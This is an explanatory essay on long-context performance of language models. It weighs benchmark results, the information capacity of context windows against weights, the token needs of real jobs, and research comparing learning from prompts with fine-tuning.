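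At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all the questions. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% overall. GPT-5.2 was more accurate when it answered, so its low total is partly due to how often it declined.

The scoring also exaggerates the decline on questions about exact numbers. An answer that is off by *k* earns 0.75<sup>*k*</sup> of a point. A count that is 1% too high earns 0.75 if the true number is 100, but only 0.06 if it is 1,000. A model with constant relative accuracy would therefore appear to get much worse as the input grew. The scoring rule does not affect questions whose answer is a label, date or name.

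A program could avoid much of the difficulty by having the model label the texts one at a time and doing the sums itself. Methods in which a model calls itself on pieces of a text work similarly. Bertsch and colleagues therefore added questions that are harder to divide up, based on transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games for which fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand. On single episodes of about 55,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored about 59%. It scored 16 points lower when it used a search tool in up to five steps instead of reading the whole transcript. The search system was simple, and a better one might close the gap.

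GraphWalks, the test Anthropic now prefers, falls between MRCR and Oolong. The prompt lists the links in a large network whose points have meaningless names. In one version, the model must name every point that links to a given one. A harder version asks for all the points a certain number of links away, so each step depends on the last. The score combines the share of correct points the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

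When GraphWalks prompts grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, Opus 4.6 fell from 95.1% to 71.1% on the easier version and from 61.5% to 41.2% on the harder one. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger network, so these declines reflect a harder problem as well as a longer prompt. On the harder version, thezvi reports 58.6% for Opus 4.7 for 256,000 to a million tokens. Opus 4.6's two scores average 51%, so Opus 4.7 seems to have done at least as well here, despite its poor results on MRCR.

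Scores from different developers are not always comparable, even on the same test. Anthropic found that the public scoring method for GraphWalks gave no credit when a model correctly answered that no points qualified. Anthropic changed the method and reworded an ambiguous instruction.

### Why performance falls

One proposed cause is that attention divides a fixed total among the earlier tokens, so a longer context spreads it over more of them. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score 10 higher than every other. Its share is then *e*<sup>10</sup> / (*e*<sup>10</sup> + *n*), where *n* is the number of other tokens. It receives 96% of the attention with 1,000 others, 18% with 100,000, and only 2% with a million. A model can compensate by learning to produce larger score differences, and the difference it needs grows only with the logarithm of the context length.

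In one experiment, Du and colleagues put all the blank space before the evidence and the question, so that the two stayed next to each other. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. A natural explanation is that some of the models' attention went to the blanks, but the researchers did not measure this.

Passages that resemble the right one draw more attention away from it than blanks do. If seven such passages each score 1 below the right one, the right one gets 28% of the attention that the eight share. Chroma's experiments support this explanation, as does the gap between needle tests and MRCR for all but the newest models. But competition from similar passages can't explain a decline when the filler is blank.

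A third possible cause is training, which gives models little practice in connecting distant passages. Du and colleagues tested this by masking the filler so that the model could not attend to it. This removed any harm from distraction or the spreading of attention, and left the distance between evidence and question as the only difference from the short version. Llama's score on the sums still fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens. The researchers attribute the drop to a bias that models acquire in training toward certain positions.

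The masking result needs some caution. Llama lost 50 points on programming problems with masked filler but only 19 with blank space, and removing a distraction should not lower the score further. Perhaps a prompt with a masked gap is so unlike anything in training that the model performs worse on it.

The recent scores fit the idea that training matters. The MRCR score doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although both have windows of about a million tokens, and Astra's score is higher still. The earlier models' lower scores were therefore not an unavoidable result of long prompts. The scores don't show whether OpenAI changed the training, the model's design or the amount of reasoning before each answer.

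### The usable window by type of task

The table gives effective context lengths based on some of these results. The standards are arbitrary, and choosing different ones can change how the models rank. In the longest MRCR range, Opus 4.6 meets a 75% standard and GPT-5.6 Sol just misses it, but both meet a 70% standard.

| Task | Model | Standard | Effective context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling eight similar items apart | GPT-6 Astra | 90% | About a million tokens |
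| Telling eight similar items apart | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | At least 256,000, but short of a million |
| Telling eight similar items apart | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | Below 256,000 |
| Finding every direct link to a point | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | About 256,000, but short of a million |
| Following a chain of links | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | Below 256,000 |
| Totals over nearly every line | Most models in the Oolong study | 50% | Below 128,000 |

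Models can find a distinctive passage almost anywhere in their nominal window, and the best current models can also find passages that have several near-duplicates. For totals and comparisons over a whole text, the 2025 models could use fewer than 125,000 tokens, even by a lenient standard. Astra and Opus 5.5 may well do better, but MRCR scores cannot establish that. Summarizing probably has a similar limit, since it also draws on the whole text. aicentral cites HELMET, a Princeton benchmark on which most models got worse at summarizing beyond 32,000 tokens, though that may not hold for current models.

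Agent developers often stay far below the nominal limit, perhaps partly because of cost. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on difficult web searches, its harness compacted the history at 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the model's window. According to *Slipstream*, Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

A model can also score poorly at a million tokens and still do ordinary work well. All Things How reports that Opus 4.7 scored 46 points lower than Opus 4.6 on MRCR at that length, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. Its scores on two tests of long web searches fell by about 4 and 2 points. Many other things changed between the two models, so a better memory for long prompts might still have helped, but weak memory for them was evidently not what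 limited Opus 4.6 on software repairs.

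## How much information a job requires, in tokens

The argument's second premise is that a long project needs more information, beyond what the weights contain, than the window can hold. A window's capacity is easy to calculate, but estimates of what a job needs range from a few thousand tokens to several billion, mostly because people mean different things by "needs".

### The capacity of a window and of the weights

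Each position in a prompt can hold any token in the model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, one token carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits. A million tokens therefore hold at most about 17.6 million bits, or 2.2 MB, roughly the size of one photo from a phone.

Real text carries less, because much of it is predictable. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) defines the information left in a text, given a model, as the length of the shortest description from which the model could reconstruct the text, and estimates it from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. A token that the model expected with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, and if that were the average, a full window would hold only 375 kB of new information. The KV cache for the same text can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the model computes it from the tokens and the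 weights, so it contains no information about the project beyond what is in the tokens.

Morris and colleagues measured how much information weights can store by training small models on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. They added data until each model could store no more, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest model in their capacity table has only 6.9 million weights, but it stored about 25 million bits (3.1 MB), which is more than a million-token window can hold.

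At the same rate, a model with 70 billion weights would hold 31.5 GB, or about 14,000 full windows. This extrapolates the measurement by a factor of ten thousand, and other experiments give lower rates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2 bits per weight when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it repeated each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight in an experiment with random labels. Even at that rate, the 70-billion-weight model would hold about 7 GB, or 3,000 windows.

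The weights can hold thousands of times as much information as the context window, but developers fill them with general knowledge, and training must repeat a fact many times to store it there. A fact about the project needs to appear in the prompt only once for the model to use it, whether or not the model learns from it in any deeper sense.

### Code, case files and company documents

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, counted the tokens in the code, documentation and configuration files of six open-source software projects. Django, a widely used framework for building websites, has 6.2 million tokens, while requests, a small library for fetching web pages, has 150,000. The text averages 4.17 bytes per token.

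At that average, the Linux kernel, one of the largest public codebases, comes to about 383 million tokens. The estimate is based on a test version from June 2026, which *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk) measured at 1.596 GB. Much of this is data that few tasks would need. The graphics driver for AMD chips alone takes up 6.35 million lines, many of them machine-generated definitions.

Most codebases are much smaller. According to *Putting It All into Context* (2025), less than 2% of the repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub have more than 100,000 lines. The startup Magic AI, in an announcement that Willison (2024) quoted, equated 100 million tokens with ten million lines, or ten tokens per line. At that rate, more than 98% of GitHub repositories would fit in a million-token window. However, that percentage counts small, abandoned projects and large, active ones equally,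 and paid work is probably concentrated in the larger repositories. The average codebase in *SWE-bench* (2023), the test from which SWE-bench Verified comes, has 438,000 lines, or over four million tokens.

Legal work has a similar range. The briefs in *BriefMe* (2025), a collection for testing models on legal writing, average 8,956 words, or about 12,000 tokens. *Multi-LexSum* (2022), a collection of civil rights cases, notes that the filings in one case can run to hundreds or even thousands of pages. AI Central's *The Context Window* puts a 300-page book at about 100,000 tokens, so a million tokens would hold about 3,000 pages, enough for most court files.

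The evidence behind a lawsuit can be far larger. In a letter to the committee that drafts the rules for American civil courts, Microsoft (2011) reported that it preserved 48.4 million pages in its average case and that its lawyers reviewed 645,750 of them. It held 17.5 GB for each employee involved, or about 1.08 million pages at the letter's conversion rate.

| Body of information | Tokens | Basis |
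|---|---|---|
| One legal brief | 12,000 | Average word count |
| The requests library | 150,000 | Direct count |
| A court file of 1,000 pages | 330,000 | Page count |
| Django | 6.2 million | Direct count |
| Documents that lawyers review in an average Microsoft case | 215 million | Page count |
| Microsoft's holdings for one employee | 360 million | Gigabytes converted to pages |
| The Linux kernel | 383 million | Size in bytes |
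| Everything Microsoft preserves for an average case | 16 billion | Gigabytes converted to pages |

The Microsoft figures are the least reliable. The company converted gigabytes to pages at a fixed rate, although images and attachments take up space without adding much text. It was also asking the committee to reduce its duty to preserve documents. Even if the true totals were a tenth as large, no current context window could hold one employee's files.

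### A year of listening

A new employee learns a lot by listening, so the amount of speech one person could hear in a year gives a rough idea of how much information a job requires. The calculation below assumes a speaking rate of 150 words a minute.

- Eight hours of continuous speech contain 8 × 60 × 150 = 72,000 words.
- At three quarters of a word per token, that is 96,000 tokens a day.
- A working year of 230 days comes to about 22 million tokens.

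A million-token window would hold about ten working days. The year's total is about three and a half times the size of Django.

This overstates what the employee needs. Nobody listens to speech for eight hours a day, and much of what people say at work repeats what they said last week. A model's weights already contain the ordinary meaning of the words and most of the general knowledge behind them. If only a tenth of the stream were new and relevant, the window could hold about 104 working days' worth.

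A sentence that the model could have guessed adds almost no information, in the sense used by Morris and colleagues, but it takes up as many tokens in the context window as a surprising sentence of the same length. Redundancy saves room only if someone removes the redundant text. *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (2026) reports a small experiment in which discarding data files from two code repositories removed 96% of their tokens and left the source code. Conversation is harder to filter because a useful remark may be in the middle of small talk.

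Fitting the whole year of speech into a million tokens would require notes about 1/22 as long as the speech. An hour-long meeting of 9,000 words would be reduced to minutes of about 400 words. People often write minutes of that length, but they may leave out details that later turn out to matter.

The estimate also omits much of what the employee learns by reading documents, looking at screens and faces, and practising the work, because a transcript of speech contains none of this. Some of the know-how may never be put into words. Sehgal and colleagues studied which files programmers change together and concluded that part of the explanation lies in the heads of the people who maintain the code. A larger context window would not help with knowledge that nobody has written down or said aloud.

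The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower than 22 million tokens. At the low end, a year's information would fill about two context windows.

### Why agents appear to use millions of tokens

Another way to measure a job is to count the tokens an agent processes while doing it. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* gives the example of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba, which averages 8 million tokens per problem, with the same text counted many times. The figure comes from the public leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026), which tests models on recent faults in real software.

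The leaderboard lists 8,137,372 tokens per problem over roughly 154 turns, within a window of 128,000 tokens. If each turn adds *g* tokens to the history and the harness resends all of it, the total after *n* turns is

*g* + 2*g* + … + *ng* = *g* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

A total of 8.14 million tokens over 154 turns implies about 680 new tokens per turn and a final history of about 105,000 tokens. As a check, 98.5% of the total were cached tokens, for which the provider reused earlier computation, leaving about 122,000 uncached. Both estimates fit within the window. The job therefore involved little more text than a 300-page book, and the model processed each token about 70 times on average.

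| Model | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Cached share | Uncached tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 1,296,667 | 92.9% | 92,000 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 62.8% | 774,607 | 77.6% | 174,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 3,056,040 | 15.7% | 2,576,000 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 54.4% | 8,137,372 | 98.5% | 122,000 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, is an upper estimate of how much distinct text each model processed. The clearest overestimate is DeepSeek-V3.2's 2.6 million tokens, most of which were probably repeats. According to SWE-rebench, the server probably ran short of memory, repeatedly dropped cached text and had to process it again.

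In other tests, too, most of the input is text the model has already processed. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, cached text makes up between 52.9% and 97.4% of the input, depending on the agent. In the web searches described in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, only 5% to 8% of the prompt tokens were new. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier studies that explain how they count tokens add up the prompts of every request, which counts repeated text each time it is sent.

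Even the amount of distinct text an agent reads overstates what a job needs, because some of that text turns out not to matter. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each task of SWE-bench Verified. On the same task, a model's most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and the extra tokens did not reliably raise the success rate. In the less economical models, around half of the actions on files were repeats, on files the model had already opened or edited.

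Larger tasks seem to exceed a million tokens of new text. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on written proposals for changes to large software systems, and it excludes cached input to avoid counting text twice. An average attempt took 1.6 million input tokens, and the model generated another 146,000. Some of the input was probably text that had dropped out of a cache or that the agent read again, so the total without repeats may be below a million. But these tasks are small compared with a year's work, so long projects very likely involve more than a million tokens in total.

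### What a single decision needs

A context window has to hold the tokens needed for each decision, not the total for the job. Suppose a company wants to check 10,000 invoices of 500 tokens each against its spending rules. The job involves five million tokens, but each decision needs only one invoice and the rules. A model with a window of a few thousand tokens could do the whole job by checking one invoice per call.

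Now suppose the company wants to find invoices that a supplier has submitted twice. Each comparison needs only two invoices, or 1,000 tokens, which fit easily in the context window, but there are about 50 million pairs. Sorting by invoice number brings duplicates together if they share a number, but if the supplier changed the number and the wording, the harness can't tell in advance which two invoices to put in the prompt.

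The text selected for a prompt can include irrelevant material. If a fraction *f* of the selected text is needed, and the selection misses nothing, a decision that needs *N* tokens requires a prompt of *N*/*f* tokens. For a decision that needs 10,000 tokens, up to 99% of the selected text can be irrelevant with a million-token window, but only about 92% with a 128,000-token window. A larger window therefore allows less precise selection, until context rot outweighs the benefit.

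Ordinary software repairs seem to require little information per decision. Sehgal and colleagues examined 752 bug fixes in three projects and found that the median fix changed two files. They then added every file directly linked to those two by import statements, which for Django gave 32 files and 114,532 tokens, or 2.7% of the project's Python code. *SWE-rebench* (2025) also reports a median of two edited files across 21,336 tasks, with ten or fewer in 95% of them. *ReFold* (2026) reports that even the harder problems in SWE-bench Pro have reference solutions averaging 107 lines in about four files.

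These figures have two weaknesses. A programmer usually has to read more files than she edits, and the directly linked files are only a guess at what else she has to read. Sehgal and colleagues also left out fixes that changed more than 20 Python files, so their sample is weak evidence about redesigning a system. *SwingArena* (2025), another software test, gives a rough idea of how many tokens wider reading takes. Twenty retrieved files came to between 8,232 and 54,483 tokens, depending on the programming language. A decision could require several times that many files, and they would still fit in a million tokens.

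### Whether anyone can tell in advance

The evidence on identification is less encouraging. Sehgal and colleagues examined 3,695 pairs of files that programmers had changed in the same commit, a saved set of changes, and found that only 23.5% of the pairs had a direct link. Following chains of links raised this to 52%, and matching tests to the code they test added less than a point. The remaining 47.3% had no connection that a program could find from the structure of the code.

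That percentage probably exaggerates the difficulty of a typical repair. A commit that changes two files adds one pair to the count, but one that changes 20 adds 190, so large commits dominate. An agent can also find an unlinked file by searching for a word or running the tests and reading the error. It can use each file it reads to find the next, so it doesn't have to identify them all before it starts.

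Finding the right code accounted for 52.4% of the uncached input in *LoLBench*, compared with 19.8% for editing. Removing text that looks unnecessary can increase the total cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that cut 38.4% of the tokens in tool results but raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Lawyers can have to read far more than they use as evidence. In its 2011 letter, Microsoft estimated that it used 142 pages as evidence in an average case, or about 47,000 tokens, after its lawyers had reviewed 645,750 pages. The company calculated the 142 pages from a survey's finding that courts see one in every thousand pages that the parties exchange. Microsoft's *Needles in haystacks* (2013) later gave 88 out of 87,500, which is so close to the same ratio that it may not be a count either. Microsoft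 also seems to be an extreme case. It reviewed about 1% of what it preserved, whereas the *Hubbard Preservation Costs Survey Final Report* (2014) found that companies on average collected and reviewed slightly less than half.

A model could do most of such a review one document at a time, since a document's relevance is often clear from its own text. The hard cases are documents that matter only in combination, such as an email that looks harmless until someone reads it next to a contract from another year.

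Sehgal and colleagues also ran a small experiment to separate selection from capacity. They gave Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, descriptions of eight real bugs in requests and Flask, another small library, and asked which file was at fault. With a word search over the project and up to 16 rounds of tool use, it named the right file in 6 of 24 trials. With the whole project in its prompt, it succeeded in 14 of 16. The search was basic, and a better one or a larger budget might have closed much of the gap. But on these tasks the smaller prompts did worse because the model failed to find the right material. Loading the whole project is not an option for Django, which is about six times too large for a million-token window.

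## Learning from a prompt compared with learning in the weights

Even if the harness puts all the right material in the prompt, the model still has to learn from it. If it can't, a larger window will not help, and something other than the context window is the obstacle to long projects.

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task because of material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "I didn't enjoy the movie". In training, the model may have seen sentences like this followed by more of the review, by a label such as "negative", or by a French translation. Putting three labelled reviews before the sentence makes it clear that a label should come next. The model could already label reviews, so the examples only select a skill it has. The model has to do more with a manual for a machine that went on sale last week, because nothing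 in its weights describes that machine. Learning to diagnose the machine's faults as well as an experienced mechanic might be harder still.

### What a prompt can't change within a layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) mathematically analyzed the limits of learning from a prompt. They compared fine-tuning (further training of the weights) with three ways of putting something before the input. An ordinary prompt consists of tokens. A soft prompt consists of optimized vectors that need not match any token. Prefix-tuning inserts such vectors at every layer. Any ordinary prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to ordinary prompts.

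Adding one prefix vector, numbered 0, adds one term to the denominator of *a<sub>ij</sub>*, the share of its attention that token *i* gives to token *j*:

*a*′<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>*) / (exp(*s*<sub>*i*0</sub>) + Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*s<sub>im</sub>*)) = *a<sub>ij</sub>* (1 − *a*′<sub>*i*0</sub>)

Every old share shrinks by the same factor. If "tomato" gave 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "fresh" and 10% to "the", a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves 30%, 15% and 5%. No prefix can move "fresh" ahead of "salad". The layer's output for the token becomes

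*t*′<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*′<sub>*i*0</sub> *v*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *a*′<sub>*i*0</sub>) *t<sub>i</sub>*

which is the old output, *t<sub>i</sub>*, pulled toward a fixed vector, *v*<sub>0</sub>. Fine-tuning changes the tables that produce the queries and keys, so it can reorder the shares in any way.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers they trained themselves. One model, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences exactly right. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort into descending order with 85% accuracy, while an optimized prefix achieved 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

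The other models learned four tasks during training: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two to each number. Nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted.

| Tasks learned in training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting up | Sorting down | 0% |
| Sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two | Any one of the four | 90% to 98% |
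| The same four | Sorting up, then adding one | 93% |
| The same four | Counting how often each number occurs | 1% |

A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve the counting task exactly, so the task itself is not hard. The researchers concluded that a prefix can bring out and combine skills learned in training, but can't add a skill that needs new attention patterns.

This result is weaker than it first appears because the formula holds only within one layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a prefix at a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values of the layers above it, and so can change what they attend to. Petrov and colleagues knew this and argued that the effect was limited, but they softened their summary in an April 2024 revision. They had described prefixes as "strictly" less expressive than fine-tuning and unable to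 learn such tasks. The revised summary says that prefixes are "potentially" less expressive and may not be able to learn them.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes do change attention significantly in large language models, and more so when they are long relative to the input. The prefixes still performed badly, so the paper questions whether fixed attention is the reason. Part of this finding fits the formula, because a prefix that takes half of the attention halves each input token's share without changing the ratios between those shares.

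The sorting model had also learned only one thing. A frontier model has trained on trillions of tokens and probably has some relevant skills that a prompt can combine for most office tasks. The theory does not establish how many real jobs resemble the counting task.

### Why a fixed model can still compute anything

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that even one layer of attention with random, untrained weights can approximate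 any reasonably smooth function, given the right soft prompt.

Hsu and Lai's construction shows how this is possible. Statisticians have long estimated a function's value at a new point by averaging its known values at other points, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Attention also computes a weighted average, so the prompt can hold a table of known points, with each location in a key and each answer in a value. For a new input, attention puts most of the weight on the nearest entries and averages their answers.

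This is consistent with the formula for a prefix. The input's own tokens keep the same ratios of attention to one another, but the answer no longer depends on those ratios. A single prefix vector always pulls the output in the same direction. With a thousand prefix vectors, different inputs attend to different vectors, so the pull depends on the input. Petrov and colleagues had explained a similar construction in 2023, noting that a table of all the answers leaves nothing to learn.

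The table can also be very long. With ten points along each dimension, a function of two numbers needs 100 entries and a function of six numbers needs a million. Hsu and Lai show that the length needed depends on how many independent ways the data vary, which may be fewer than the number of dimensions. The theorems show that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it fits in a context window or that anyone can find it.

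Ordinary text is more restricted than soft prompts because there are finitely many texts of a given length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000<sup>32,000</sup> tasks that map one input token to one output token and only 32,000<sup>*n*</sup> prompts of *n* tokens, so some of these tasks need a prompt of at least 32,000 tokens, about as long as the full table of answers. But most useful tasks follow rules, and a rule can be stated in a few words if the model already understands those words.

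Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved several limits for text prompts and a fixed transformer.

- If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its effect on the average token of the answer fades as the answer gets longer.
- If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the transformer gives nearly the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token, because the prompt drowns out the question.
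- A prompt that someone has tuned on a set of examples can be relied on to work on new cases only if the number of examples is at least roughly proportional to the prompt's length.

Yu and colleagues note that their results don't conflict with the universality theorems, which rely on soft prompts or on transformers built for the purpose. Yu and colleagues' theorems describe what happens as lengths grow without limit, so they don't show at what length the problem begins. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on MRCR at up to a million tokens suggests that, at least for this model, a short question still affects the answer in a very long prompt.

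The expectations a model forms in training also limit what a prompt can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. The new task is to predict a coin whose chance of heads is either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. After one head, the correct forecast for another head is 82%, but the model gives 67%. Putting nine heads and a tail in the prompt raises its forecast after one head to 85%. But if the first real toss is a tail, the model still gives heads a 77% chance, when the correct figure is 18%. Example tosses can make the model more certain of one bias, but they can't teach it that only two biases are possible. In the paper's experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't remove the limit. Fine-tuning was more flexible because it could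 change how the model updates its forecasts.

None of this settles what a frontier model can learn from a prompt in practice, which takes experiments.

### Learning from supplied documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn new material from documents and use it. The researchers, from Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. Some documents are fiction, such as the complete legal system of an invented country. Others alter real facts or come from narrow specialties. A set takes an expert about 20 hours to write. The inputs average 10,400 tokens and none exceeds 65,000, so all fit easily in current context windows. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

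The tasks fall into four groups: reasoning with specialist knowledge, applying a system of rules, following a procedure, and discovering patterns in data or working within a simulated environment. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, for five of the ten models tested.

| Model | All tasks | Knowledge | Rules | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
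| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

These scores are low for short documents that contain everything the model needs, partly because the marking is strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a solution has to meet all of them. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would solve only about 25% of the tasks. Criteria aren't independent and some tasks are much harder than others, so GPT-5.1's real rate per criterion is probably below 92%, but it could still be far above 23.7%.

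In one task, the documents describe the software commands for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and asks for a command, which does not exist, to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but left out the documented request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the task's four criteria.

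Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, often assigning more than one cause to a failure. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the documents in 55% of its failures, misapplied something in 62%, and broke a formatting instruction in 35%. The formatting errors reflect a lack of care more than a failure to learn. Stronger models ignored less of the material but misapplied it about as often as weaker ones. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

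The tasks in the last column of the table come closest to learning from experience, and they have the lowest scores. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, which is better than its overall result. The column's average is low because of the tasks based on observational data and simulated environments, so it doesn't show that models can't infer a law from examples.

Better prompting seems to help only a little. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over putting all the documents in the prompt. It also traced about 17,500 specification items to their origin and found that 95.5% had a basis in the task or its documents, most often an explicit statement. *CLBench-V* (2026), a newer test with images, has separate levels for finding evidence, applying new information and learning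 new knowledge, which should make it easier to tell which of the three a model fails at.

All ten models in the CL-bench study date from 2025, and scores on other long-context tests have since risen a great deal, so 23.7% is not a reliable estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. However, newer models don't always score higher on CL-bench. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1, partly because it more often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long documents. The scores also don't show whether the same models would have done better after training on the documents.

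### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made that comparison for simpler material. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, the same facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked about things that followed from the facts but were not stated in them. Most of the facts used nonsense words so that the model could not already know them.

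One set contained 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model then had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another set contained pairs of premises, such as that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, from which the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. On both sets, the model did better with the facts in the prompt than after training on them.

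The largest difference came from an older dataset of fictional celebrities. Each training text names a person and then gives a description, such as the director of a certain film. In the test, the model is given the description and must supply the name. With the dataset in the prompt, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, because it always chose a name that had followed a description during training.

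The researchers also built a more realistic set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with nonsense words. Learning from the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts in this set, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. When the articles mentioned a category only once, to name its parent category, the prompt had almost no advantage.

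Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They put the training texts in a model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked about as well as putting the texts in the prompt, and often better. The model could evidently store the conclusions in its weights, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't lead it to draw them.

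The two studies rank the methods differently because they measure different things. Petrov and colleagues asked which behaviours each method could produce with the best possible prefix or weights, while Lampinen and colleagues asked what a model concludes from a given text. Fine-tuning can produce more behaviours and still make worse use of a few thousand sentences.

The evidence is limited to one older model and mostly concerns facts, although a preliminary test with an invented calculation procedure showed a similar pattern. On the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because longer prompts caused interference. So the prompt's advantage may not hold when the material runs to millions of tokens.

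### Patel, Amodei and what would settle it

The best-known claim that prompts are not enough comes from Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2025. Patel thought models did some tasks passably from the start but did not get better at them. In his experience, changing their standing instructions improved them far less than a human employee improves by studying her own failures and picking up small efficiencies with practice. He thought this ability to improve contributed more to people's usefulness than raw intelligence.

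Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested the opposing view in a 2026 interview with Patel, that long contexts may be enough. On that view, an employee's months on the job amount to a large body of text, and a model that can process all of it at once does not need its weights changed. Dou and colleagues similarly see learning from supplied documents as an alternative to retraining, which is expensive and can damage a model's existing knowledge.

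Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Patel interviewed in October 2025, has compared the context window to working memory. The comparison supports the case for learning from a prompt, because people can use what is in working memory directly and exactly, which fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues. But it also supports the case for learning in the weights, since people don't keep the skills of their profession in working memory, and nobody learns the saxophone by holding instructions in mind.

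In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi was less skeptical than Patel on many points. In his view, once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make a model do something, he won't have to work it out again. This is a fair reply for tasks that stay the same, but a weaker one when an employee is valuable for adapting to tasks that change.

Both sides could be overlooking poor generalization as a cause of slow learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize much worse than people do. If a model learns less from each example than a person would, it will learn slowly whether it learns from the prompt or through changes to its weights.

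An experiment on a job with feedback, such as editing transcripts for a demanding client, could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect the client's corrections on 1,000 transcripts. They would put the corrections in the prompt of one copy of a model, train a second copy on them, and give them to a human editor. They would then test all three on new transcripts after 10, 100 and 1,000 corrections.

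- If the prompted copy keeps improving and stays level with the human, Amodei is right about this job.
- If it stops improving while its window still has plenty of room, and the trained copy goes on improving, that supports Patel.
- If it stops improving only when the window is full or context rot sets in, the limit is the context window and not the use of text as a medium.
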